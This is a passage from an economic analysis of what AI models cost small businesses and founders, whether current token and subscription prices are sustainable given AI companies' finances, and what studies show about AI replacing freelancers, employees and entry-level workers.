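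The open-weight option is most useful here for bulk work. A shop could have DeepSeek-V4-Pro draft descriptions for 1,500 products, using a lot of background material for each, for less than $100. The model scored well below the leading models on Artificial Analysis's index in the summer, so the shop would give up some quality. Someone would also have to read all the descriptions.

### $1,000 a month

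With $1,000, a firm of five could buy everyone a $100 plan and keep $500 for metered use. Or it could spend the whole amount on tokens and get 4,166 attempts with GPT-6.2 Sol. But if each result takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take 347 hours, about a month's work for two full-time employees.

If the $1,000 also has to cover review at $3 per attempt, it buys 308 attempts, with $74 going to OpenAI and the rest to reviewers. On the same terms, $100 buys 30 attempts and $20 buys six. A small firm runs out of reviewing time long before it runs out of tokens, unless most of its tasks are long.

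If the firm spent the $1,000 on running an open-weight model on its own machine, including someone's time to maintain it, it would need to run more than 15,000 tasks like Rolfes's each month, or about 500 a day, to pay less per task than DeepSeek's hosted price. Privacy may be a better reason than cost for the firm to run the model itself.

### The same $100 in 2023

At launch, GPT-4 could not have done Rolfes's task in one pass, because the standard version could handle only 8,192 tokens at once, input and output together. A founder would have had to cut the material into at least eight pieces. The larger version cost twice as much and was still too small, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. If the task had fit in the standard version, it would have cost $2.52 at launch prices of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so $100 would have bought 39 attempts.

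GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, could take 128,000 tokens of input but write only 4,096 tokens per reply. The task's 12,000 tokens of output would have taken three replies, and the customer would have paid for the input each time. At list price, the task would have cost at least $2.16, so $100 would have bought at most 46 attempts. If the customer had paid for the input only once, the task would have cost 96 cents, the same as with Fable 5.2 today. With GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest current OpenAI model in this comparison, $100 buys more than 8,000 attempts.

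Other work had no AI price in 2023, because no AI could do it acceptably at any price. Even in late 2025, agents failed nearly all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the models of 2023 would surely have done worse. The projects that agents have since become able to complete have no earlier AI price from which to calculate a percentage fall, so the sensible comparison is with the freelancer's fee.

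ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, the same as in 2023. Labour has become slightly more expensive. If wages have risen by about a tenth since then, $100 now buys around 20 minutes less of a junior's time.

### One month for a founder

A hypothetical founder needs a simple website, a small advertising campaign and a list of 300 companies that might buy from her. She values her time at $30 an hour. The hours and most of the prices below are assumptions.

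Her AI bill is about $65. She buys ChatGPT Plus for $20 and uses it to plan, write the ads and draft emails. She budgets about $28 for four long agent runs, at $7.09 each, to build and correct the website. (Plus would probably cover some of these runs, but it is safer to budget for them.) For the list, an agent makes three web searches per company, which cost $9 in total at OpenAI's price of 1 cent per search. If reading the results takes 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per company, GPT-6.2 Sol adds $7.50.

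She also has costs that AI doesn't remove. Web hosting, a domain name and email software come to $50, checked contact details cost 20 cents each, and running the ads costs $300. She also works 24 hours herself: ten on the website, five on the campaign, five checking the list, and four learning the tools and connecting everything.

The freelancer in the comparison charges $45 an hour and needs 40 hours. The part-time employee works 20 hours a week at a loaded labour cost of $30 an hour.

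| | AI and founder | Freelancer | Part-time employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $65 | – | – |
| Hosting and software | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Contact data | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Advertising | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Paid labour | – | $1,800 | $2,610 |
| Founder's time | $720 (24 hours) | $240 (8 hours) | $300 (10 hours) |
| **Total** | **$1,195** | **$2,450** | **$3,320** |

Using AI halves the cost compared with hiring the freelancer, although the AI is only 5% of the bill. The founder is mostly replacing paid labour with her own. She works 16 more hours and keeps $1,735 more in cash, or $108 for each extra hour. If she could earn more than that by seeing customers, she would be better off hiring the freelancer.

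The AI route would cost as much as the freelancer only if her own work grew from 24 hours to about 66. That could happen to someone who has never built a website and keeps asking an agent to fix a fault she can't describe. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the employee, who would work 87 hours in the month and probably have time left over to answer customers or follow up with prospects. A freelancer may also use AI and charge less than assumed here.

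Any of the three routes could easily produce no sales in the month. At the $7.53 per click that Ju and Aral paid, $300 of advertising brings about 40 visitors, too few to test ten versions of the ad. If 5% of the 300 companies reply to an email and a fifth of those agree to a meeting, she has three meetings. Because production is cheap, she can try again next month with another product or audience, but she has to pay for the advertising each time.

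### Where wages are low

The same AI is much more expensive relative to wages where pay is lower. The $20 price of a subscription would pay for nearly seven hours of work at $3 an hour, but only 40 minutes at $30 an hour.

Anthropic notes that Claude Pro's price varies by region, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* mentions localised prices for Go in some markets. Local prices aren't always lower, though. *Google AI Subscriptions 2026*, a guide on the website Tax Heal, puts Google AI Pro at ₹1,950 a month in India, about the same as the American price at recent exchange rates. For metered use, OpenAI's price page lists prices in dollars, with no discount for poorer countries. OpenAI charges 10% more to customers who need their data processed in a particular region.

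Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking an AI's attempt takes six minutes. Rolfes assumes success rates of 90% for a leading model and 75% for a cheap one. With those rates, and a person redoing the failures, the expected costs are:

| | Labour at $30 an hour | Labour at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $30.00 | $3.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 90% success | $6.96 | $1.56 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 75% success | $10.74 | $1.29 |

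AI still saves money at $3 an hour, but it cuts the cost by about half instead of three quarters. The better choice of model also changes. At $30 an hour, Fable is worth its higher price because each failure wastes an expensive hour. At $3, redoing the work costs so little that the cheaper model wins. (The success rates are Rolfes's assumptions about older models, so the order matters more than the exact figures.)

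Long agent runs are the hardest to justify. An agent that costs $11 per successful coding task saves money over a worker paid $3 an hour only if the task would take the worker about four hours or more.

If the founder's time and the employee's each cost $3 an hour, the freelancer charges $4.50 an hour, and everything else stays the same, the founder's month costs $547 with AI, $614 with the freelancer and $701 with the employee. The saving from using AI instead of the freelancer shrinks from 51% to 11%, and would disappear if the AI bill doubled.

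Future price cuts should therefore matter more in these places. When labour costs $30 an hour, Fable's tokens make up 14% of the cost of the task in the table, so a tenfold price cut would save little. At $3 an hour they make up 62%, and the same cut would reduce the total by more than half. Someone who sells to American clients from a low-wage country is already in a better position, because she earns dollars and can hire local people to check the work.

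### What small buyers go without

Large companies can negotiate prices, but small buyers can get some discounts too. Anthropic's comparison of its plans shows better terms for committing to spend more only for enterprise customers who buy through its sales staff. However, Anthropic also sells individuals bundles of extra usage below the normal rate, worth up to $2,000 a month on Pro and Max. OpenAI takes 30% off metered requests that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight, and its batch service halves the price. At half price, $100 buys 833 attempts at Rolfes's task with GPT-6.2 Sol. A founder who lets her prospect research run overnight can probably save as much per token as many large customers do.

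The lack of expert colleagues is a bigger disadvantage. A company with its own lawyers and engineers can have them check contracts and payment code written by AI. A founder who used AI because she couldn't write the code herself also can't tell whether that code stores customers' card details safely. Two hours of review by an experienced developer would cost about $188 at the median software developer's loaded cost, nearly three times her whole AI bill. She could probably skip the review for a page that lists opening hours. But a wrong answer that reaches a customer or a regulator can cost hundreds of dollars by Rolfes's estimate, so for payments, personal data and contracts she would do better to buy an established service than to have an agent build one.

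She also gets less help when something goes wrong. OpenAI's support staff don't investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit early. Anthropic may train on a Pro or Max customer's chats unless she opts out, but by default it doesn't train on Team or Enterprise chats. She should opt out before pasting in a list of customers. Metered use can run up a bill while she sleeps, so it is worth setting the monthly spending cap described in Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

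Some of the most capable systems aren't available to every small buyer. OpenAI limits its specialist models for biology and cybersecurity to approved customers. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to two verification programmes that were open only to American organisations, according to Notebookcheck. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so a small buyer who needs a website or a sales email loses almost nothing by using Fable 5.1. The restriction matters more to a small security firm, or to any firm outside the United States whose competitors have access to Mythos 5.1. The companies also use new models internally before release, when no subscription includes them.

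## Will cheap access last?

A founder who plans around a $65 monthly AI bill assumes that prices won't jump. Some investors and analysts think today's prices are too low to last, because the companies that sell AI have lost billions of dollars. Whether they are right depends on which costs the prices fail to cover. A company that charges less than it costs to run its model loses more with every sale, so it must eventually raise prices, cut costs or stop selling. If it covers that cost but not the cost of developing its next model, it can carry on for as long as investors will fund the development.

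### The case that prices are too low

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion. To break even by raising prices alone, it would have had to charge 2.6 times as much without losing any customers.

Anthropic's losses are smaller, but it has promised to spend far more than it earns. Its commitments come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the year from October 2026, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news report. That is more than the $67.8 billion Anthropic would take in over a year if sales stayed at their level in the third quarter of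 2026. Many of its customers, by contrast, can cut their usage or leave at little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

*The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, May 2026) argues that AI companies cut prices when cash is plentiful and they want market share, and raise them when cash is tight. OpenAI's leading model had become more expensive by then, and its price rose again in September, which fits the argument. But in November both OpenAI and Anthropic cut their top prices, even though Anthropic's computing bill was still growing fast. A higher price for a new model is also weak evidence that the old one was subsidized, since the new model may cost more to run.

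Rolfes makes the stronger claim that the lowest prices are below the cost of running the models, and that private credit funds the difference. He expected Anthropic's stock-market filing to make solvency a pressing question.

### Serving a model and developing the next one

That filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out in October, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter.

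| Anthropic, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| All computing, for customers and research | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of the year, according to Kahn, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That is 15 cents per dollar of revenue, a margin of 85%. Research and development cost another $9.7 billion, or 60 cents. (Kahn describes the research figure as computing and infrastructure, but it exceeds Anthropic's total computing bill for the period, so it probably includes salaries.) Selling, administration and everything else cost about 30 cents. Costs totaled $1.04 per dollar of revenue,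 so prices about 4% higher would have covered them if customers had bought the same amount.

The 15-cent figure depends on how Anthropic divides its computers between customers and research, which outsiders can't check. But even if every computer Anthropic paid for in those six months had been serving customers, the cost would have been 55 cents per dollar of revenue. So on average, Anthropic is not selling below the cost of serving, although it could be for particular customers or products.

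Anthropic's margin on serving its models has also grown quickly. DeLong, an economist, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. SemiAnalysis now puts it at 85%, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. At that margin, serving costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so Anthropic could cut its average price by three quarters and still earn the old 38%, though it couldn't then pay for its research out of revenue.

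An AI company can't easily stop its research either. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter falls by 96% in its first year, mostly because rivals release better models. The typical leading model's revenue in dollars fell by only 8%, because the market grew so fast. If the market stopped growing, a company that sold only its existing models would soon have few customers. Development is therefore a continuing cost, and prices have to cover it eventually unless investors keep paying.

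Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. It blamed $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Without these price cuts and discounts, revenue would have been about 3.5% higher.

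OpenAI may look very different. It has a huge number of users who pay nothing, and its reported 2025 totals don't show how much it spent serving paying customers. But Anthropic's accounts looked just as bad in early 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that it then spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, five times the ratio a little over a year later. A large loss at a company growing this fast is weak evidence that its prices are too low.

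### Flat fees and heavy users

Sellers do lose money on some subscribers. In the case Gomes described, two days of use came to at least nine times the monthly fee at list prices. If each dollar of use at those prices costs the seller 15 cents, serving that customer for two days cost about 1.3 times what he paid for the month. By the same rough estimate, a seller starts losing money on a $20 plan after about $135 of use at list prices. The real figure is probably higher, because Anthropic's revenue includes discounted sales, so its cost per dollar of use at list prices is below 15 cents.

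Subscribers' fees as a group covered the cost of serving them, unless Anthropic records some of their use under another heading, such as marketing. About $13.1 billion of the company's first-half revenue came from businesses paying for what they used. The remaining $3.2 billion, from everyone else, was more than the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent serving all its customers.

In 2026, companies have dealt with heavy users mostly by keeping the advertised fee the same and metering the most expensive use, as Anthropic does with Fable on its Pro plan. This raises the price for someone who wants the best model. Other changes, such as the larger allowance for agents on OpenAI's $100 plan, have favoured subscribers.

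Large customers are getting something closer to a flat fee. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving businesses into multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in exchange for cheaper tokens. The customer risks paying for more than it needs.

### What keeps prices down

The hosts of open-weight models don't have to recover the cost of training them. If OpenAI and Anthropic both doubled their prices, a buyer could switch to an open-weight model about as capable as the best closed models of a few months earlier, at close to the cost of running it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which matters to buyers who can't use Chinese models.

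Other estimates of the delay range from 2 to 10 months. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts it at 2 to 3.5 months on Artificial Analysis's index, down from nearly ten months in December 2024. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* finds 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers can't easily tune their models to. The longer delay may be more accurate for real work. Even then, a seller can charge a high price for a given ability for less than a year before a cheap substitute arrives.

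However, somebody has to pay for the next open-weight model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of these models as depending more on economics than on ability, and suggests that companies with closed models may pull ahead by training on feedback from their own users. If the makers of open models stopped releasing new ones, buyers would keep those they had already downloaded. Those models put a nearly permanent limit on the price of today's level of ability, but a similar limit on the price of next year's depends on the makers' funding.

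Too much investment could also lower prices. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so if demand falls short, it will have idle machines and a strong reason to sell time on them cheaply. Investors would lose money, but customers might benefit, at least until the companies stopped building new capacity. Anthropic warns in the filing that it may have to reduce its token prices.

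### Three different forecasts

The price of AI as capable as today's will very probably keep falling. Algorithms and hardware have been improving, margins are wide at the one large company whose costs are known, and open-weight models limit what anyone can charge. Suppose prices rose 2.6-fold overnight, enough to close the gap between OpenAI's 2025 revenue and spending. If the price of a fixed level of ability then fell by 71% a year, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, it would return to its starting point in about nine months. If algorithms stopped improving and only the 30% yearly fall in hardware costs continued, that would take a little under three years. A shortage of chips could push prices up for a while, as Anthropic found when it had to rent computing capacity at short notice.

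**The price of the best model** is much harder to predict, and it could rise or fall. Du found that the prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, but flagship prices followed no steady trend. Companies set flagship prices according to how much the newest abilities are worth to customers and how soon a rival is likely to match them. A future model that could do a month of a programmer's work might sell for several times today's rates and still cost less than the programmer.

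**A typical bill** will probably go up, because customers have been adding work faster than prices have fallen. Anthropic's established customers spent about nine times as much in September 2026 as they had a year earlier. Some of that increase came from customers leaving its rivals, so the average business's total AI bill has grown less. A small firm with a fixed amount of work can still expect to pay less for it each year.

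A 2.6-fold price rise would matter little where wages are high. In the earlier example with $3 of review, the cost of a finished $30 task would rise from $13 to $14.60. The founder's month would cost $1,299 instead of $1,195, still far less than with the freelancer. Where labour costs $3 an hour, the same price rise would increase the cost of her month from $547 to $651, making the freelancer cheaper at $614.

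### When money can't buy access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had described the government's early access to new models as voluntary.

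For 19 days, those two models were unavailable at any price. A firm that had built its customer service on one of them would have had to switch immediately to a weaker model, with no time to test it. Ordinary model retirements are easier to plan for. In Zhang and colleagues' data, companies typically give about five months' notice.

Companies may also decide not to sell their best models. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use. Small buyers wouldn't lose anything they have now, and the price of today's ability could keep falling, but the gap between their tools and the AI companies' own could grow. Open-weight models are about three months behind the models that companies sell, and further behind the ones they keep for themselves.

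A firm can protect itself fairly cheaply against losing access to a model. It can keep a set of past jobs with known good answers and test them on a second company's model and on an open-weight one, so that it knows in advance which work it could move to each. No government or seller can remotely withdraw a model that the firm has already downloaded, though the law could still restrict its use.

### How a subsidy would show itself

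Higher prices for unchanged models would be the clearest sign that cheap access is ending, especially if several companies raised prices as funding became scarce and computing costs stayed level. Such price rises have already happened on a small scale, when introductory offers on two popular models ended. Another sign would be if companies cut what a subscription includes while keeping the fee and model the same.

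Independent hosts of open-weight models offer a better test of Rolfes's claim that the cheapest prices are subsidised. A host with no model of its own to promote has little reason to sell at a loss for years. If such hosts shut down or raised prices when credit became scarce, even though chip rents had not risen, the lowest prices had probably been subsidised. If they stayed open and kept their prices the same, the claim would look wrong.

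Company accounts could settle the question more directly, but Anthropic's leave out the necessary figures. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to publish how many tokens they process and their revenue and cost per token, much as American oil producers must report their output, average price and cost per barrel. Anthropic's future margins will also be hard to compare with its past ones. It used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the cost as the capacity became available, but it is increasingly leasing equipment and spreading the cost over time.

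Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was $1.3 billion. Its headline loss of $104 billion is a poor guide to whether cheap access will last, because $94.3 billion of it came from accounting rules that count a rise in the company's own value as a loss on the shares it owes to investors.

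## Have employers replaced hired labour with AI?

If AI stays cheap, employers have a lasting reason to hire fewer people for the work it can do. AI has clearly taken over some tasks, as at the company whose developers doubled the number of code changes they produced. There is also fairly good evidence that firms have bought less from freelancers and hired fewer junior programmers. The evidence that AI has reduced total employment is much weaker. A firm can give AI half of a marketer's tasks and keep the marketer, or drop its freelancers while its own staff grows.

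### Why cheaper work may not mean fewer jobs

The break-even condition shows whether AI is the cheaper way to attempt a task, but not how much of the work customers will buy once the price falls. Suppose AI takes over part of a job, so that each unit of output needs only a share s of the labour it used to. If AI is nearly free, labour is the only other cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to s times its old level.

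How much more customers buy depends on ε, the price elasticity of demand. A 1% price cut raises sales by about ε%, so sales grow by a factor of s^(−ε). Each sale needs s times as much labour as before:

> employment after ÷ employment before = s × s^(−ε) = s^(1−ε)

If a website that used to need ten hours of work now needs six, s is 0.6. If ε is 0.5, customers buy 29% more websites, and employment falls by 23% (0.6^0.5 ≈ 0.77). If ε is 1.5, they buy more than twice as many, and employment rises by 29% (0.6^−0.5 ≈ 1.29). If ε is exactly 1, the extra demand offsets the hours saved on each website, and employment does not change.

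The share of labour that remains, s, can be larger than it looks because it includes checking and redoing the AI's work. In the earlier example, a $30 task with a $3 review still needed $12 of labour, so s was 0.4. With a $15 review, s was 0.8.

Labour is rarely the only cost, and this makes job losses more likely. If labour is half of the price, removing 40% of it lowers the price by only 20%, so customers have less reason to buy more. Starting from 100 workers, with s at 0.6:

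| ε | Workers needed if labour is the only cost | Workers needed if labour is half of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 129 | 84 |

If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall, sales don't grow, and 60 workers are enough.

The formula also treats all workers as interchangeable. If the remaining work is mostly design and checking, a firm may want the same number of people but fewer beginners. The formula covers only existing products, whereas *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models an economy in which AI also makes new projects cheaper to start. In that model, hours on existing products fall at once and new activity builds up slowly, so job losses appear before the new jobs.

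Finally, ε differs between a firm and its whole market. A web designer who cuts her prices can win customers from other designers, so her sales may double even if the total number of websites barely changes. Studies that follow individual firms can therefore find AI creating jobs even if the industry is losing them.

### Freelance contracts

Freelancers are the easiest workers for a firm to drop, because it owes them no severance pay and can let a contract lapse. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) looked for signs that firms had done this. He works for Ramp, which processes card and invoice payments for businesses, so he could track what its customers paid to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic.

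The study included only firms that had used a marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid none in the same quarter of 2025.

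These totals can't show that AI replaced the freelancers. AI's share rose by more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the new AI spending must have gone on something other than replacing freelancers. Stevens therefore sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022. By late 2025, the group with the highest freelance share had cut that share by 15 percentage points relative to the group with the lowest, and had raised its AI share by 0.8 points more.

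In the study's best-known result, the heaviest users spent $0.03 more on AI for each $1 less they spent on freelancers. The next group spent $0.30 more, though that estimate was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Both figures are the rise in AI spending divided by the fall in freelance spending.

Stevens concludes that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper, and Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, a summary for customers, puts it at "roughly 25x". Neither ratio gives that number, since three cents on the dollar would be a 33-fold saving and 30 cents a 3.3-fold one. The rounded changes for the heaviest users, 0.8 points and 15 points, work out to about 5 cents on the dollar, or a 19-fold saving. Stevens reasonably thinks the true saving lies between the two groups' figures, but a range from 3 to 33 doesn't support a headline of 25.

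The way he chose the firms probably exaggerates the fall in freelance spending. He grouped them by their spending in a single quarter, so a firm halfway through a large freelance project would have landed in the top group and then cut back when the project ended, with or without AI. Every firm in the sample was also using freelancers at the start, so firms that began later aren't included to offset those that stopped.

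There are also signs of an earlier trend. The heaviest users were already spending significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their spending had begun to fall a year before ChatGPT. Stevens acknowledges this and points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted. (He also counts July to September 2022 as the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, which actually came on 30 November.)

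The study's ratio leaves out much of what firms spend on using AI. It doesn't count AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta, the cost of running models, or the wages of employees who write the instructions and check the results. Stevens gives the example of a firm that replaces $100,000 of freelance work with $10,000 of AI, saving $90,000. If checking cost 24% of the freelancers' pay, as in OpenAI's GDPval estimates, and people had to redo three jobs in ten, the saving would fall to $36,000.

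The biggest problem is that nobody knows whether the same work still got done. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 less on freelancers. It drops $600 of the work and does the other $400 with $30 of AI and $300 of an employee's time. Ramp's records would show 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar cut, but the firm would have saved only $70 on the $400 of work that still got done.

Stevens's results are therefore decent evidence that firms which relied on freelancers moved some of that money to AI, but poor evidence of how much cheaper the work became. The ratio of 3 to 5 cents may mostly reflect the price of tokens, because Wang and colleagues found that one AI attempt, before any checking, cost a similar 4% to 10% of freelancers' prices.

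Data from the marketplaces also point to lost work. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release (summarised in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, 2026). Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Both falls are relative, so a rise in posts in the comparison group would also contribute to them.

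Individual freelancers seem to have lost less than the fall in job posts suggests. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) cites a study of Upwork by Hui and colleagues, which found that writers who still got work had 4.7% fewer jobs and 5.1% lower monthly income. These averages leave out writers who stopped getting work altogether. Freelancers may also have limited their losses by changing what they applied for. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) cites evidence that they spread their applications over new niches after generative AI arrived.

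It isn't clear whether a good reputation protects a freelancer from being replaced by AI. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* describes better freelancers as less affected, but *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes research in which top-rated freelancers fared no better than others and may have done worse. A client who paid extra for a reliable writer may save the most by switching to AI. The type of skill probably matters more than reputation. Stevens cites a study in which demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew.

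*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, compared people's use of ChatGPT with clients' requests on Upwork and found no simple pattern of substitution. Some, but not all, of the activities gaining share on Upwork were common in ChatGPT. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same category and month.

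Both companies have an interest in that conclusion. The comparison is also limited, because an activity can gain share on Upwork while the total amount of work shrinks, and posted budgets don't show what clients paid. But the result fits the idea that clients now do small writing jobs themselves and hire freelancers for larger, more technical projects.

### Employees at firms that buy AI

Ramp's second study found the opposite pattern for employees. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) combined Ramp's payment records with staff numbers from Revelio Labs, a company that builds employment histories from online professional profiles. Their data covered 21,559 American firms, of which 5,633 had started paying for AI. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

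Kharazian and colleagues split the adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months. The top third spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month, and the rest spent an average of $2.78. They compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that hadn't yet adopted AI but later did.

| Change over the two years after adoption | Heavy AI spenders | Light AI spenders |
|---|---|---|
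| All employees | +10.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Entry-level employees | +12.0% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Sales | +10.3% | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Engineering | +7.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |
| Marketing | +5.7% (weak evidence) | +1.4% (not significant) |

These results are evidence against the idea that buying AI usually leads a firm to cut staff, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the hiring. Adopters differed from other firms from the start, as 34% had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted AI. Comparing early adopters with later ones removes some of that difference, but a start-up that has just raised money may still buy AI tools and begin hiring in the same month.

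Kharazian and colleagues tested 11 months from before the heavy spenders bought AI, and in 3 of them these firms were already diverging from their comparison group. When they looked at each sector separately, the increase was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies, where it was 13.4%.

The sums also make it hard to believe that AI spending caused the hiring. The average heavy spender had about 27 employees, so its AI cost roughly $900 a month, or $10,800 a year. A 10.2% increase in staff is 2.7 people, who at the group's average salary would cost about $342,000 a year. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the same doubt. AI spending may have grown after the first three months, but it would have needed to grow enormously to explain that much hiring. More likely, growing firms bought more of everything,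 including AI.

Even if AI did help these firms grow, their rivals may have shrunk. In a response quoted by Fortune, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters" while exposed occupations shrink across the economy. In the formula, a single firm's ε is high even where the market's ε is low.

Ramp's two studies are compatible, because a firm can stop using a marketplace and hire an employee who does the same work with AI. If firms often did this, the first study's figure of 3 cents omits the largest part of the cost, the new employee's wages.

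### Entry-level hiring

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and the latest version runs to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with, and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

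Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it grew by 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have stood at 110% of their old level, and they actually stood at 89%:

> 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

The widely quoted 19% is a shortfall relative to other young workers, up from 15% a year earlier. The number of jobs fell by 11%. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

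The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Separations, which include resignations and layoffs, fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. Base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may make it harder to train juniors. To test such explanations, they compared young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed occupations and adjusted for each one. They did this for firms with continuous records since 2018 and again for a larger set with records since 2021:

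| Adjustment | Gap, firms tracked since 2018 | Gap, firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Interest rates explain very little of the gap in this test. The measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall, and it looked much the same without technology firms or computer occupations.

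Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Adjusting for it cuts the gap by at least half, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. These data can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

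Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The ADP clients in the sample tend to be large, and a larger share of their workers are in exposed occupations than in the country as a whole. The survey comparison stops in 2024, before some of the widening, but it is a good reason not to apply the 19% to all young Americans.

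Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell where people handed over tasks, with no similar fall where they used AI as an assistant. That difference points towards AI as a cause, since higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce it.

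Stronger evidence about cause comes from a study of programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub, which launched Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for large companies in January 2023. Buying new software at such firms involves lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers, who already met regularly to review the GitHub contract. Firms whose review came up sooner were more likely to adopt Copilot sooner, and they had set their review dates before Copilot existed.

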